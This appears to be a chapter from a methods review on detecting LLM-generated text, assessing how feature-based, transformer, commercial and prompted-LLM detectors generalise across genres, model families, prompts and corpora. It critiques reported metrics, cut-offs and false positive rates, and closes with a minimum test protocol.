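To hold out a genre, someone building a detector with texts from ten genres trains it on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this for each genre. To hold out a model family, such as Meta's LLaMA models, the builder removes all of the family's texts from training, because texts from even one model could expose the detector to patterns the others share. Holding out a genre and a family together is harder but closer to real use, since a teacher may need to check lab reports written by a model released last month.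 A prompt test changes only the instructions and keeps the genre and model the same.

These tests help locate the cause of a failure. Testing on an outside corpus is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the genre, models, prompts and cleaning all change at once.

El Attar and colleagues ran most of these tests with their linear classifier, which uses 284 features. Each figure below is an average over the classifiers in that row.

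| Test texts | Classifiers | Macro F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar genre | 10 | 0.903 | 0.906 | 0.986 |
| Unseen genre | 10 | 0.800 | 0.809 | 0.964 |
| Familiar model family | 7 | 0.741 | 0.833 | 0.985 |
| Unseen model family | 7 | 0.624 | 0.729 | 0.957 |
| Unseen genre and family | 70 | 0.602 | 0.689 | 0.951 |
| Four new genres, two new models | 1 | 0.811 | 0.811 | 0.883 |

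### The order survives but the cut-off fails

AUROC stays above 0.95 in the first five rows, so the classifiers still ranked the texts well, but the cut-off set during training no longer suited these texts.

The classifiers' errors were mostly human texts mislabeled as machine-generated. When the genre and model family were both unseen, a typical test set had about 2,900 human texts and 440 machine texts. The average accuracy of 0.689 and average recall of 0.808 imply that the classifiers flagged roughly 35% of the human texts and missed only about 3% of the machine texts. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the same error rates would give a macro F1 of about 0.80 instead of 0.602, but a 35% false positive rate would still be too high to justify accusing anyone based on the classifiers' results.

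A better cut-off would help a lot. If the scores are roughly normal, an AUROC of 0.951 means that a suitable cut-off could bring both error rates to about 12%. A stricter cut-off with a false positive rate of 5% would still catch about three quarters of the machine texts. Setting the stricter cut-off requires only human texts from the new genre.

One possible cause of the shift is the count of words that occur only once in the whole data split, because the size of the test set affects this count for every text.

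### Which families and genres are hardest?

The results for individual families seem to show that some are much harder to detect than others when they are missing from training:

| Family | Models | Macro F1, family in training | Macro F1, family held out | Macro F1 with constant error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9 | 0.913 | 0.715 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA | 6 | 0.786 | 0.692 | 0.69 |
| FLAN-T5 | 5 | 0.766 | 0.670 | 0.67 |
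| OpenAI | 3 | 0.555 | 0.610 | 0.61 |
| BigScience | 3 | 0.656 | 0.594 | 0.61 |
| GLM | 2 | 0.627 | 0.562 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI | 2 | 0.881 | 0.527 | 0.57 |

But the held-out scores rise with the number of models in each family. The seven tests appear to use the same 28,741 human texts, so a family with few models has fewer machine texts but the same false positives, which lowers its precision. The last column gives the calculated scores for a hypothetical detector that flags 30% of human texts and misses 5% of machine texts in every family, assuming that each model contributed equally to the test set. These scores are all within 0.04 of the held-out scores. The held-out scores therefore provide almost no evidence about which families are hardest to detect.

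The score on OpenAI's texts rose from 0.555 to 0.610 when OpenAI's models were missing from training. El Attar and colleagues suggest that these texts share markers with those of other LLMs, and that a classifier can learn the shared markers from a varied training set. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier trained only on OpenAI's texts had a poor cut-off, since the single-family classifiers seldom ranked texts badly.

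Comparisons between genres are fairer, because each genre's test set has similar numbers of human and machine texts. Scores fell by more than 20 points for three genres when they were missing from training: the very short stories of ROCStories (0.931 to 0.698), the everyday scenarios of HellaSwag (0.957 to 0.745) and the TLDR news items (0.916 to 0.713). The score for scientific writing rose by about one point, from 0.913 to 0.925.

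Length probably explains some of this. El Attar and colleagues compared the human texts of different genres and found that these three differed from the others mainly in token counts, syllable counts and other measures of size. If a genre's texts are much shorter than the training texts, several of their standardised features will have extreme values whether a person or a model wrote them. The WritingPrompts stories were unusually long but lost only 8.6 points, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

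The last row of the first table hides a failure on one of its four new genres:

| New genre | Macro F1, GPT-4 | Macro F1, GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| Film reviews | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Answers to medical questions | 0.885 | 0.806 |
| Dialogues | 0.488 | 0.443 |

On dialogues, the classifier's decisions were no better than guessing, although its AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-5.6-sol. None of the ten training genres consists of conversation. A developer who saw only the overall score of 0.811 would not know that the classifier failed on dialogues. GPT-5.6-sol was harder to detect than GPT-4 in every genre except news.

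### Changing the prompt

El Attar and colleagues tested a different prompt on one genre, arguments from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. In their main corpus, models continued openings written by people. For a second dataset, they asked GPT, LLaMA and Mistral models directly to answer posts. A classifier trained and tested on these direct replies was 98.8% accurate.

| Training texts | Test texts | Models | Accuracy | AUROC |
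|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | Direct replies | all | 0.480 | 0.553 |
| Continuations | Direct replies | OpenAI and LLaMA only | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| Direct replies | Continuations | all | 0.777 | 0.786 |
| Direct replies | Continuations | OpenAI and LLaMA only | 0.908 | 0.939 |

They conclude that matching the model families matters more than matching the prompts. Training on fewer but more relevant models did make a large difference, which the easier test set doesn't explain. In the first row, the classifier caught 25.8% of the machine replies. Even if it had missed every reply by Mistral, it could have caught no more than 39% of the rest, while the classifier in the second row caught 90%. The classifier trained on the full set may have learned to look for flaws that the small, older models have but current chatbots don't.

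The experiment is weaker evidence that prompts matter little. Even when the model families matched, a classifier that had not trained on direct replies was 14 points less accurate on them than one that had, and it flagged 20% of the human texts as machine-generated. The source of the human texts and the exact models changed along with the prompt, so any of these changes could have lowered the accuracy.

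### From one corpus to another

Pudasaini and colleagues tested classifiers when genres, models and prompts all changed at once. They trained four kinds of classifier on PAN and on COLING, using the 30 of their 38 features that they had selected for each corpus, and tested each classifier on both. The scores below are F1 for the machine class. The last row is for a detector that flags every text, calculated from the shares of human and machine texts in PAN's validation set and in a COLING sample that they analysed.

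| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Flagging everything | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.784 |

All four classifiers did well within PAN. The SVM had an FPR of 6.0% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 2.0%, while the random forest and the logistic regression each flagged more than 10% of human texts as machine-generated. In ten-fold cross-validation, the standard deviation of F1 was below half a point for every classifier, but this shows stability only on texts from the same corpus.

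After training on PAN, all four classifiers scored lower on COLING than a detector that flags every text as machine-generated. After training on COLING, only the logistic regression clearly beat that baseline on PAN. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that COLING's greater variety makes detectors more robust, or that COLING is the harder corpus. Both may be true, but these scores are poor evidence for either. When most texts are machine-generated, any detector that flags nearly everything gets a high F1 for the machine class.

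They also place their PAN result of 0.973 second on the competition's leaderboard. Their error rates match misclassifying 77 of the 1,277 human texts and 47 of the 2,312 machine texts in the public validation set, but the leaderboard uses a hidden test set. Results on the two sets are not comparable, and competitors usually scored lower on the test set than on the validation set.

In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) trained boosted trees on several thousand frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. An earlier version of their method had transferred badly between genres, so they collected 563,571 texts from PAN and six other datasets. Even with the added data, their average over five performance measures fell from 0.976 on the public validation texts to 0.921 on the unaltered texts in the hidden test. In the organisers' final ranking, published in *Overview of the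 “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025), their system scored 0.897 over all the test subsets, below the 0.922 of a simple SVM that used word frequencies.

The hidden test also included 22 human texts on unfamiliar subjects, and the average system wrongly flagged 15% of them as machine-generated. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute these errors entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to LLMs. But two texts are only about 9% of the 22, so some systems must have flagged others too.

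### An F1 of 0.81 with most human texts flagged

Pudasaini and colleagues give the full error counts for their best COLING detector, the random forest, on 10,000 COLING texts:

| | Flagged as machine | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine texts | 6,141 | 139 | 6,280 |
| Human texts | 2,753 | 967 | 3,720 |

The detector missed only 2.2% of the machine texts, but it flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as machine-generated, a false positive rate of 74%. These texts come from the corpus it trained on, so a change of corpus did not cause the failure.

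The F1 score for the machine class makes the problem hard to see. It is 2 × 6,141 / (2 × 6,141 + 2,753 + 139), or 0.81, slightly above the 0.803 in the main results, perhaps because the sample is different. Flagging every text as machine-generated would have scored 0.77. F1 for the human class is 2 × 967 / (2 × 967 + 139 + 2,753), or 0.40, so macro F1 is 0.61. Accuracy is 0.71, compared with 0.63 for flagging every text.

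Pudasaini and colleagues rank this detector seventh in the COLING competition based on its F1. But the competition used macro F1, and Wang and colleagues report scores of 0.791 for the seventh-place team and 0.734 for the organisers' baseline. The detector's macro F1 of 0.61 is below both, so it doesn't support a rank near seventh. The official test set also has a larger share of human texts, 47% instead of 37%.

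In a more extreme example from PAN, one competitor's system flagged every human text in the hidden test as machine-generated, yet Bevendorff and colleagues list its average F1 as 0.906. Some of the test subsets contain only machine texts, so a system that flags everything gets a perfect score on them.

### Models newer than the training texts

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested the PAN-trained SVM and the COLING-trained random forest on texts from three LLMs that came out after both corpora. This test set contains no human texts, so they could measure only the false negative rate (FNR).

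| Model | Texts | FNR, trained on PAN | FNR, trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.3% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

The COLING detector missed few texts by GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but this is weak evidence that it can recognize machine text, because it also flagged 74% of the human texts in COLING. It flagged 81.6% of Gemini's texts, which is not much higher, so it may hardly distinguish them from human writing.

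The PAN detector's results are more informative because its false positive rate on PAN was only 6%. It caught nearly all the texts from DeepSeek and Gemini but missed almost a quarter of those from GPT-5.2. However, its false positive rate on human texts about the same subjects is unknown. A test on new models needs matching human texts, because without them a detector that labels every text machine-generated would get a perfect score.

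### What SHAP revealed about the errors

To find out why the random forest failed, Pudasaini and colleagues compared the SHAP values of its false positives and false negatives. The largest difference was in paragraph count (0.109), followed by compression ratio (0.097). This comparison can mislead because false positives have high scores by definition and false negatives have low ones, so the SHAP values of any influential feature will tend to differ between them, whether or not that feature caused the errors.

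Comparing the human texts that the detector flagged with those it passed is more useful:

| Texts | Median paragraphs | Average words | Median words | Average compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, flagged | 1 | 221 | 171 | 0.574 |
| Human, passed | 17 | 421 | 212 | 0.628 |
| Machine, flagged | 1 | 243 | 198 | 0.535 |
| Machine, passed | 3 | 177 | 183 | 0.724 |

The detector had evidently learned to treat single-paragraph texts as machine-generated. The human texts it flagged had a median of one paragraph, so at least 1,377 of them had only one. At least half of the human texts it classified as human had 17 or more. Pasting an essay into a form that deletes line breaks would therefore make it look more machine-like, even with the wording unchanged.

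The compression ratio depends on a text's subject and length as well as its wording. Technical texts compress well because they reuse a limited vocabulary, and Pudasaini and colleagues found such texts among the false positives.

They name short length as a third cause of errors. On average, the human texts that the detector passed were almost twice as long as those it flagged. The medians are much closer, at 212 and 171 words, so a minority of very long texts must account for most of the difference in averages. Length clearly matters for texts of a few dozen words, where many of the features stop working, but it explains less about the typical error.

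SHAP can identify features that may be raising the false positive rate (FPR), such as paragraph count, but it can't show that removing them would help. To test that, a builder has to retrain the detector without paragraph count and see whether the FPR falls.

### Features on different scales

Some of the failure to transfer between PAN and COLING may come from the software. The PAN-trained model relied most on part-of-speech diversity. This feature averages about 2.3 for human texts in PAN but 12.0 in COLING, which is too high for an entropy of part-of-speech tags. Within PAN, the human and machine averages differ by only 0.13.

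If the cross-tests used these values, every COLING text was far outside the range the PAN-trained models had learned. A decision tree would send all of them down the same branch whenever it tested this feature, so the model's best feature would not help tell them apart. In a logistic regression, the feature could outweigh all the others. An SVM with a curved boundary can give nearly the same score to every text far from its training texts. Any of these effects could make a detector put most texts in one class, which would fit the F1 scores, since they are close to those from flagging every text.

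Word entropy and the hapax ratio also seem to be defined differently in the two corpora. Recomputing all the features with one script and repeating the test would show how much of the loss comes from real differences in the writing.

Results on the Ghostbuster benchmark only partly fit this explanation. The benchmark's average part-of-speech diversity is about 13, so PAN-trained models should fail there too. The PAN-trained SVM did do badly, with an average F1 of 0.640. Labelling every text as machine-generated would score 0.80 if the tests kept the benchmark's ratio of two machine texts to each human one. But a combination of all four PAN-trained classifiers scored 0.946.

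Pudasaini and colleagues credit the improvement to combining classifiers, but a gain of 30 points is surprisingly large for that. The scores of the other three classifiers would show whether one of them transferred well on its own. If one did, the classifier that was best on the training corpus was the wrong choice for new texts, and the mismatch in scale can't have ruined all four.

### Neural detectors under the same tests

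Detectors built on learned vectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar texts. Xia and colleagues trained two detectors for each of the 168 combinations of model, prompting strategy and source in their corpus, one using XLM-RoBERTa and the other DeBERTa, both pre-trained language models. They then tested the detectors on texts that differed from the training texts in one of these three conditions at a time. Half the texts were human-written, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

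Accuracy was nearly perfect when the genre, model and prompt were the same in training and testing. Among the prompts, the three-shot strategy, which shows the model three human texts, reduced accuracy the most, to between 80% and 89% when it appeared only in training or only in testing. Detectors trained on texts from Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's texts.

Accuracy fell most when the source of the text changed. Detectors trained on research abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news articles, while those trained on product reviews or factual answers did better.

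Wang and colleagues observed a similar decline in the COLING competition. Their RoBERTa baseline had a macro F1 of 0.959 on texts drawn at random from the same data as its training texts, 0.816 on an intermediate test set drawn from other datasets, and 0.734 on the final test set.

### Can changes in features explain the failures?

Xia and colleagues tried to explain the losses with 80 linguistic features. For each feature, they calculated how far the gap between human and machine texts changed from training to testing:

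Shift = (human average − machine average in training) − (human average − machine average in testing)

Suppose pronouns make up 4 percentage points more of the words in human texts than in machine texts during training, but only 1 point more during testing. The shift is then 3 points. They calculated the correlation between these shifts and the detectors' accuracy, ignoring its sign. The table gives the strongest correlation for each kind of change. Bonferroni correction is a strict adjustment for having tested many features.

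| | Prompt changes | Model changes | Source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy values per detector type | 1,008 | 196 | 112 |
| Strongest feature, DeBERTa | passive voice, 0.109 | past tense, 0.416 | passive voice, 0.296 |
| Strongest feature, RoBERTa | present tense, 0.116 | "it", 0.385 | passive voice, 0.287 |
| Features left after correction, DeBERTa | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Features left after correction, RoBERTa | 3 | 28 | 0 |

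No feature explains every case, and even the strongest explain little. The past tense accounts for 17% of the variation (the squared correlation), and when the prompt changes, the best feature accounts for about 1%. The two types of detector also respond to different features, although they were trained on the same texts.

With only 112 accuracy values, a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to stay significant after the correction, while 0.11 is enough with 1,008. The zeros for source changes therefore don't mean that features matter less there. Passive voice falls just short of the threshold at 0.296 in one column, while a much weaker correlation passes in another.

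Some individual settings have far stronger correlations. For reviews by Llama, the number of short sentences correlated with accuracy across prompts at above 0.7. Each such setting has only 36 accuracy values, and with 80 features to compare, the strongest correlation could reach 0.4 by chance, but a value above 0.7 is harder to explain that way.

The method also cannot detect accuracy losses that are equal in both directions. A shift from reviews to news has the opposite sign to a shift from news to reviews, so if a detector lost 20 points of accuracy each way, the two results would cancel out and the correlation would be close to zero. The correlations therefore mostly reflect cases where transfer works better in one direction than in the other. Using the size of each shift without its sign would test the more natural idea that any large shift lowers accuracy.

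Xia and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't establish a cause. Abstracts contain more passives than the other sources, and detectors trained on abstracts transfer badly, but abstracts also differ from news in vocabulary, structure and purpose. Someone building a detector can treat a large feature shift as a warning that it may fail, but a small shift doesn't mean the detector will work.

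### A minimum test protocol

All these tests should be taken as a best case where people may try to hide the use of an LLM, since rewriting machine text generally makes it harder to detect, as Bevendorff and colleagues and Ochab and colleagues both found. The following steps are the least a builder should do before anyone relies on a detector:

1. Fix the features, the classifier and the cut-off before looking at any test results.
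2. Hold out each genre in turn, then each model family, then each combination of the two. If the corpus has several kinds of prompt, hold out each of those as well.
3. Test on at least one outside corpus that resembles the texts the detector will classify, and include models newer than the training data.
4. Compute the features of every corpus with the same script, and compare their ranges. If a feature's test values lie outside almost all of its training values, find out why before going further.
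5. Include human texts of the same genre in every test, even if the purpose is to try a new LLM.
6. Report the FPR, FNR and AUROC of each test, with the number of texts and the result for the worst genre. If a detector flags none of 300 human texts, its true FPR could still be as high as 1%.
7. Compare the detector with one that flags everything and with classifiers that use only word count or paragraph count.
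8. If AUROC stays high but the error rates don't hold up, reset the cut-off with human texts from the new genre and test again on different texts. If AUROC falls too, the detector needs new training texts or different features.

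## How readable features compare with vector-based detectors

The builder of a readable detector needs to compare its error rates with those of a vector-based detector on the same texts. If the vector-based detector makes far fewer mistakes, the readable one is hard to defend, especially to people it has wrongly flagged. The builder also needs to test whether people can use the readable detector's explanations, because naming the features doesn't guarantee that they can.

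### How a transformer turns text into a vector

Most vector-based detectors use a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies LLMs. Researchers fine-tune a transformer that has already learned from large amounts of text, which means training it further on labelled examples. The smaller version of RoBERTa processes a text in four steps:

1. A program splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each one.
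2. Twelve layers of calculation update these vectors. Each layer mixes in information from the surrounding tokens, so "position" ends up with different numbers as a noun and as a verb.
3. The vector of a special token at the start serves as a summary of the whole text.
4. A small classifier turns the summary vector into a score. Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers behind every step until the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

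The classifier in the last step can be a weighted sum, as in logistic regression, but its inputs have no individual meaning. One reason is that many different sets of coordinates produce the same scores. Suppose a text has the vector (3, 4) and the weights are (2, 1), for a score of 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Rotating both by the same angle can turn them into (5, 0) and (2, −1). The text's second coordinate has changed from 4 to 0 and its weight has changed sign, but the score is still 5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 10. Applying the same rotation to the weights and every text's vector would leave every score unchanged.

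Fine-tuning optimizes only the detector's scores, so the individual coordinates of its vectors need not correspond to properties a person could name. A property such as formality may still be present as a combination of hundreds of coordinates. Researchers can test for this by training a second classifier to predict formality from the vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain information about formality, but the detector may not use it.

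### Thousands of word weights

Giving every word in the vocabulary its own weight is a middle option between using a few dozen linguistic features and using learned vectors. Each input is easy to understand, but there are far too many to take in at once.

In *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tested an interpretable classifier on fiction. They cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. Their linear classifier has 30,302 features, one for each word or punctuation mark in the training excerpts. It classified 98.1% of the test excerpts correctly, compared with 93.1% for a random forest using the same features.

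People did much worse. The researchers showed 119 participants five pairs of excerpts each and asked which excerpt in each pair came from the LLM. Participants were right 297 times out of 595, almost exactly what guessing would give. They had 90 seconds per pair, and few were native English speakers. People who read a lot of chatbot text might do better.

The classifier can colour each word of an excerpt by its weight. In one example, "very" and "said" count towards human authorship, and "remarked" and "managed" count towards machine authorship. GPT-4.1 often replaced "said" with verbs such as "responded" and "mentioned", and 14 of the 17 dialogue verbs the researchers examined were more typical of its versions. This fits the evidence that newer models use a more varied vocabulary than people do.

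Other weights have little to do with LLMs. The spelling "to-day", British expressions and French phrases count as signs of human authorship because the human authors were British novelists of the 1920s and 1930s. The word "exited" never occurs in the human training excerpts but occurs 61 times in the machine ones. A living novelist who writes "today" and "exited" would therefore look more machine-like. All the test excerpts came from the same twelve novels as the training excerpts, so the 98.1% measures how well the classifier separates Christie and Sayers from GPT-4.1, not people from LLMs in general.

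The word weights revealed this problem. A transformer fine-tuned on the same excerpts could have learned the same shortcut, but its coordinates would not have revealed it.

But Suvanto and colleagues explained only 190 of the features (0.6%) by hand. When they set 100 frequent words with large weights to zero, accuracy fell only to about 88%, so much of the evidence is spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. In Lipton's terms, the classifier is decomposable but not simulatable, meaning that a person can understand each part but can't work through the whole model. A single verdict is easier to follow, since an excerpt has only about 135 tokens and a reader can look up the weight of each.

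Word weights also have to be relearned for each language. For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), the same team trained separate classifiers for British and Swedish documents. They cite a study in which people correctly identified 67% of human texts but as few as 32% of machine texts, so people judged about two thirds of both kinds to be human.

### Five kinds of input on the same blog posts

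*SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared most of this range on one test set. The human texts are 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT. For each post, an LLM inferred a short brief, and five other LLMs wrote new posts from that brief. The test posts come from companies absent from the training data.

Madler's own features describe a post's structure, or how it presents its argument, evidence and voice. Each feature is a multiple-choice question, such as whether the conclusion restates the thesis. An LLM, Gemini 3.6 Flash, answers the questions for each post, and boosted trees classify the post from those answers.

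| Input | Number of features | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about writing style | 27 | 0.881 |
| The nine most reliable questions about structure | 9 | 0.901 |
| All questions about structure | 176 | 0.970 |
| Weights for single words and word pairs | 5,000 | 0.993 |
| Stylometric measurements | 144 | 1.000 |
| ModernBERT, a fine-tuned transformer | learned vectors | 1.000 |

The 144 named stylometric measurements matched the transformer's accuracy. The task was easy, however, and Madler acknowledges that formatting accounts for part of the perfect stylometric score. For example, some of the human posts are interviews or transcripts, which the LLMs almost never produced.

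The structural classifier has a fairly high false positive rate (FPR) despite its macro F1 of 0.970. It made 29 mistakes on 1,740 test posts and missed nine machine posts, so it must have flagged 20 of the 290 human posts (6.9%) as machine-written.

Madler argues that structure is harder to disguise than wording. To test this, Madler had each LLM reword its own test posts while keeping their claims. The number of machine posts that the structural classifier missed rose from nine to 18, and its macro F1 fell from 0.970 to 0.961. The macro F1 for the style questions fell by almost the same amount, from 0.881 to 0.871. Madler's table for the reworded posts leaves out ModernBERT and the word weights. The result shows that structural features survive this kind of rewording, but not that they survive it better than the alternatives. Madler works for Sitefire, a company with a commercial interest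 in web content.

### A reversal that mostly comes from the cut-off

In a harder test, El Attar and colleagues compared their linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses 284 features, with three other detectors trained on the same data. These were Longformer, a transformer designed for long texts; FastText, which averages learned vectors for the words of a text; and GLTR, which relies on word probabilities.

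| Detector | Macro F1, familiar texts | AUROC, familiar texts | Macro F1, new texts | AUROC, new texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 0.907 | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.892 |
| SVM, 284 features | 0.832 | 0.969 | 0.811 | 0.883 |
| FastText | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.605 | 0.634 |
| GLTR | 0.458 | 0.729 | 0.498 | 0.624 |

Longformer has a higher macro F1 on familiar texts, while the linguistic features have a higher macro F1 on new genres and models. The second result is not a strong argument for readable features, because Longformer ranks the new texts about as well as the SVM does. Their AUROCs differ by 0.009, which could easily be chance with only about 800 human texts in that test.

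The placement of the cut-offs explains most of the reversal. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, the AUROC values imply that, with equal numbers of human and machine texts, Longformer would classify about 81% of the new texts correctly and the SVM about 80% if their cut-offs were well placed. Longformer's actual average recall was 72%, and the SVM's was 81%. Longformer therefore lost about nine points to a badly placed cut-off, while the SVM's cut-off happened to suit the new texts.

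On familiar texts, the same calculation gives about 94% for Longformer and 91% for the SVM. With good cut-offs, learned vectors would therefore lead readable features by about three points on familiar texts and by almost nothing on new ones.

### What the competition results say about accuracy

According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025*, the winner, mdok, had an F1 of 0.989 on the hidden test set, with an FPR of 0.6% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 1.8%. Pudasaini and colleagues' SVM had an F1 of 0.973, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the SVM was tested on the public validation texts.

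*mdok of KInIT* (Macko, 2025) allows a fairer comparison because it includes results on the validation texts for five LLMs fine-tuned as classifiers. Their F1 scores range from 0.9985 to 0.9996, which corresponds to between two and seven mistakes on 3,589 texts, compared with 124 for the SVM with linguistic features. Even the organisers' simple SVM with word weights did slightly better than the one with linguistic features, with an F1 of 0.980.

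The word-weight SVM's F1 fell to 0.904 on the hidden test, which shows how much harder that test was. If the linguistic features had lost as much, their F1 would have been about 0.90, well below mdok's.

Fine-tuned LLMs, like other detectors, are less accurate on texts from sources they weren't trained on. Macko also tested them on MIX2k, which draws on 18 datasets, 75 text generators and seven languages. The five LLMs that were nearly perfect on PAN were only 57% to 65% accurate on MIX2k, compared with 55% for the word-weight SVM. The finished mdok reached 70%, but that figure is probably a little too high because Macko had used MIX2k to choose between versions of it.

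A better cut-off might have helped, but the published scores aren't enough to tell. AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places for each of these LLMs on MIX2k. That would happen if Macko had computed AUROC from yes-or-no labels on a balanced set instead of from graded scores. AUROC would then not measure how well the graded scores rank the texts.

Learned vectors had a clear advantage in the COLING competition. Pudasaini and colleagues claim seventh place for a random forest, but on macro F1, the official measure, it would fall between the 27th and 28th of the 35 ranked teams. According to Wang and colleagues' account of the competition, the top three teams all used fine-tuned transformers and scored about 0.83. The fourth combined linguistic features with the outputs of two fine-tuned LLMs, so the approaches can work together, but its rank isn't enough to tell how much the linguistic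 features added.

### Commercial detectors and prompted LLMs

Schools and publishers can also buy a detector. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) points out that buyers need low false positive and false negative rates, for instance to check that students wrote their assignments or that customers wrote product reviews. By that standard, a readable detector with a false positive rate of 6% faces strong competition from commercial detectors.

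In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose LLMs. They gave each LLM one text and a standard prompt, with no examples, tools or web access. Their main test used 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and academic writing.

Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught about 97% of the fully machine-generated texts. Among 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Even allowing for chance, their true false positive rates on texts like these are probably below 0.1%. The feature-based detectors were all tested on different corpora, so the comparison isn't direct, but the gap is very large.

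One reason for caution is that one of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. Another is that the human texts exclude other languages and documents that seemed to contain machine-written or machine-translated passages. Many of the datasets were also public before the LLMs were trained, although accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower on 200 stories newer than their training data. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram had labelled human, but some of those flags may be correct because nobody knows for certain who wrote the articles.

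The result also depends on the LLM. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose was 55% for GPT-4o, 75% for GPT-5.2 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, wrongly flagged 14% of the fully human texts in that sample. A teacher who pastes an essay into whichever chatbot is at hand can't assume it will be as accurate as the best published results.

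Texts that LLMs had only rewritten or polished were harder to detect. The strongest LLMs labelled 77% to 81% of them as machine-written, partly because the datasets count even very lightly edited texts as machine-written. In the most lightly edited version of one dataset, the LLM had changed a median of 2% of the words.

Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram, a commercial detector. A linear classifier with named features costs almost nothing to run once it is built, and a school can run it on its own computer without sending students' work to a company.

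### Does the explanation describe the decision?

An explanation of a detector's score is faithful if it describes what produced the score. Explanations of a linear classifier with named features are faithful because the classifier computes its score by adding up the features' contributions, which can be listed directly. With a neural detector, software has to estimate the reasons afterwards.

One common method, LIME, deletes random words from a text, records how the detector's score changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the explanation. SHAP can score individual words in a similar way. But deleting words leaves broken sentences that may be unlike the detector's training data, so its scores for them may have little to do with its original decision. A list with one number per word also can't show how a word's role in a transformer depends on its neighbours.

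Suvanto and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe such explanations as often incomplete and unreliable, and sometimes contradictory. They prefer a linear classifier because its explanations are exact, and they see no need for a more complex model when a linear one is already nearly perfect. This last point is convincing for their excerpts, but less so for PAN, where the fine-tuned LLMs made far fewer mistakes.

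Prompted LLMs explain their verdicts in ordinary language. Desai and colleagues asked for a list of observations, each with a quotation and a note of whether it suggested human or machine writing and how strongly, followed by the reasoning, the decisive factors and the verdict. The explanations mention familiar signs of machine writing, such as hedged claims and openly stated morals. Explanations from different LLMs mostly cited the same evidence for a given text and interpreted it the same way, but were less consistent about which piece of evidence had decided the verdict.

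We can test such a reason by changing the detail it cites and seeing whether the verdict changes. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as a sign that the text was older than LLMs. Desai and colleagues therefore changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. For Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon, at most four verdicts changed on who wrote the prose, and at most four on who had the ideas. Running the original prompt a second time changed as many verdicts.

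Dates therefore seldom caused these verdicts, though other clues to a text's age may have remained. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, however, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts about the ideas, so the same reason can determine one LLM's verdict without affecting another's.

On texts with human ideas and machine prose, Opus 5.5's accuracy at judging the prose fell from 80.3% to 35.4% when it used the date argument. Changing the dates made little difference, so Opus 5.5 probably mentioned them mainly when a text already looked human for other reasons.

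The explanations can still be useful. Asking for observations before the verdict raised accuracy, in one case by more than ten points, so writing them down seems to affect the decision. The explanations can also suggest features to measure. When Desai and colleagues asked LLMs which company's model had written a text, the explanations associated Claude with spaces around dashes, GPT with a missing comma before the last item in a list, and Gemini with mixed curly and straight quotation marks. Someone building a detector can count all three and test whether they separate human and machine texts.

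LLMs may also use evidence that no feature list contains. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. If an LLM recognises a writer's style, it may judge the text human on that basis but then give more ordinary reasons for its judgement.

A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision, such as flagging an essay because it has only one paragraph, but it lets the person accused see the reason and object.

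### Can non-specialists use the explanations?

El Attar and colleagues cite research suggesting that non-experts often find explanations of black-box classifiers hard to interpret. Named features can be hard to interpret too, since few students could dispute a verdict based on dependency relations.

Another approach is to show the reader passages of known origin that resemble the suspect text. El Attar and colleagues mention one such detector, ExaGPT, by Koike and colleagues, but object that examples usually give only a local picture of what machine text is like. Readers may find two similar passages easier to judge than a dependency distance, but they have to trust the software's measure of similarity.

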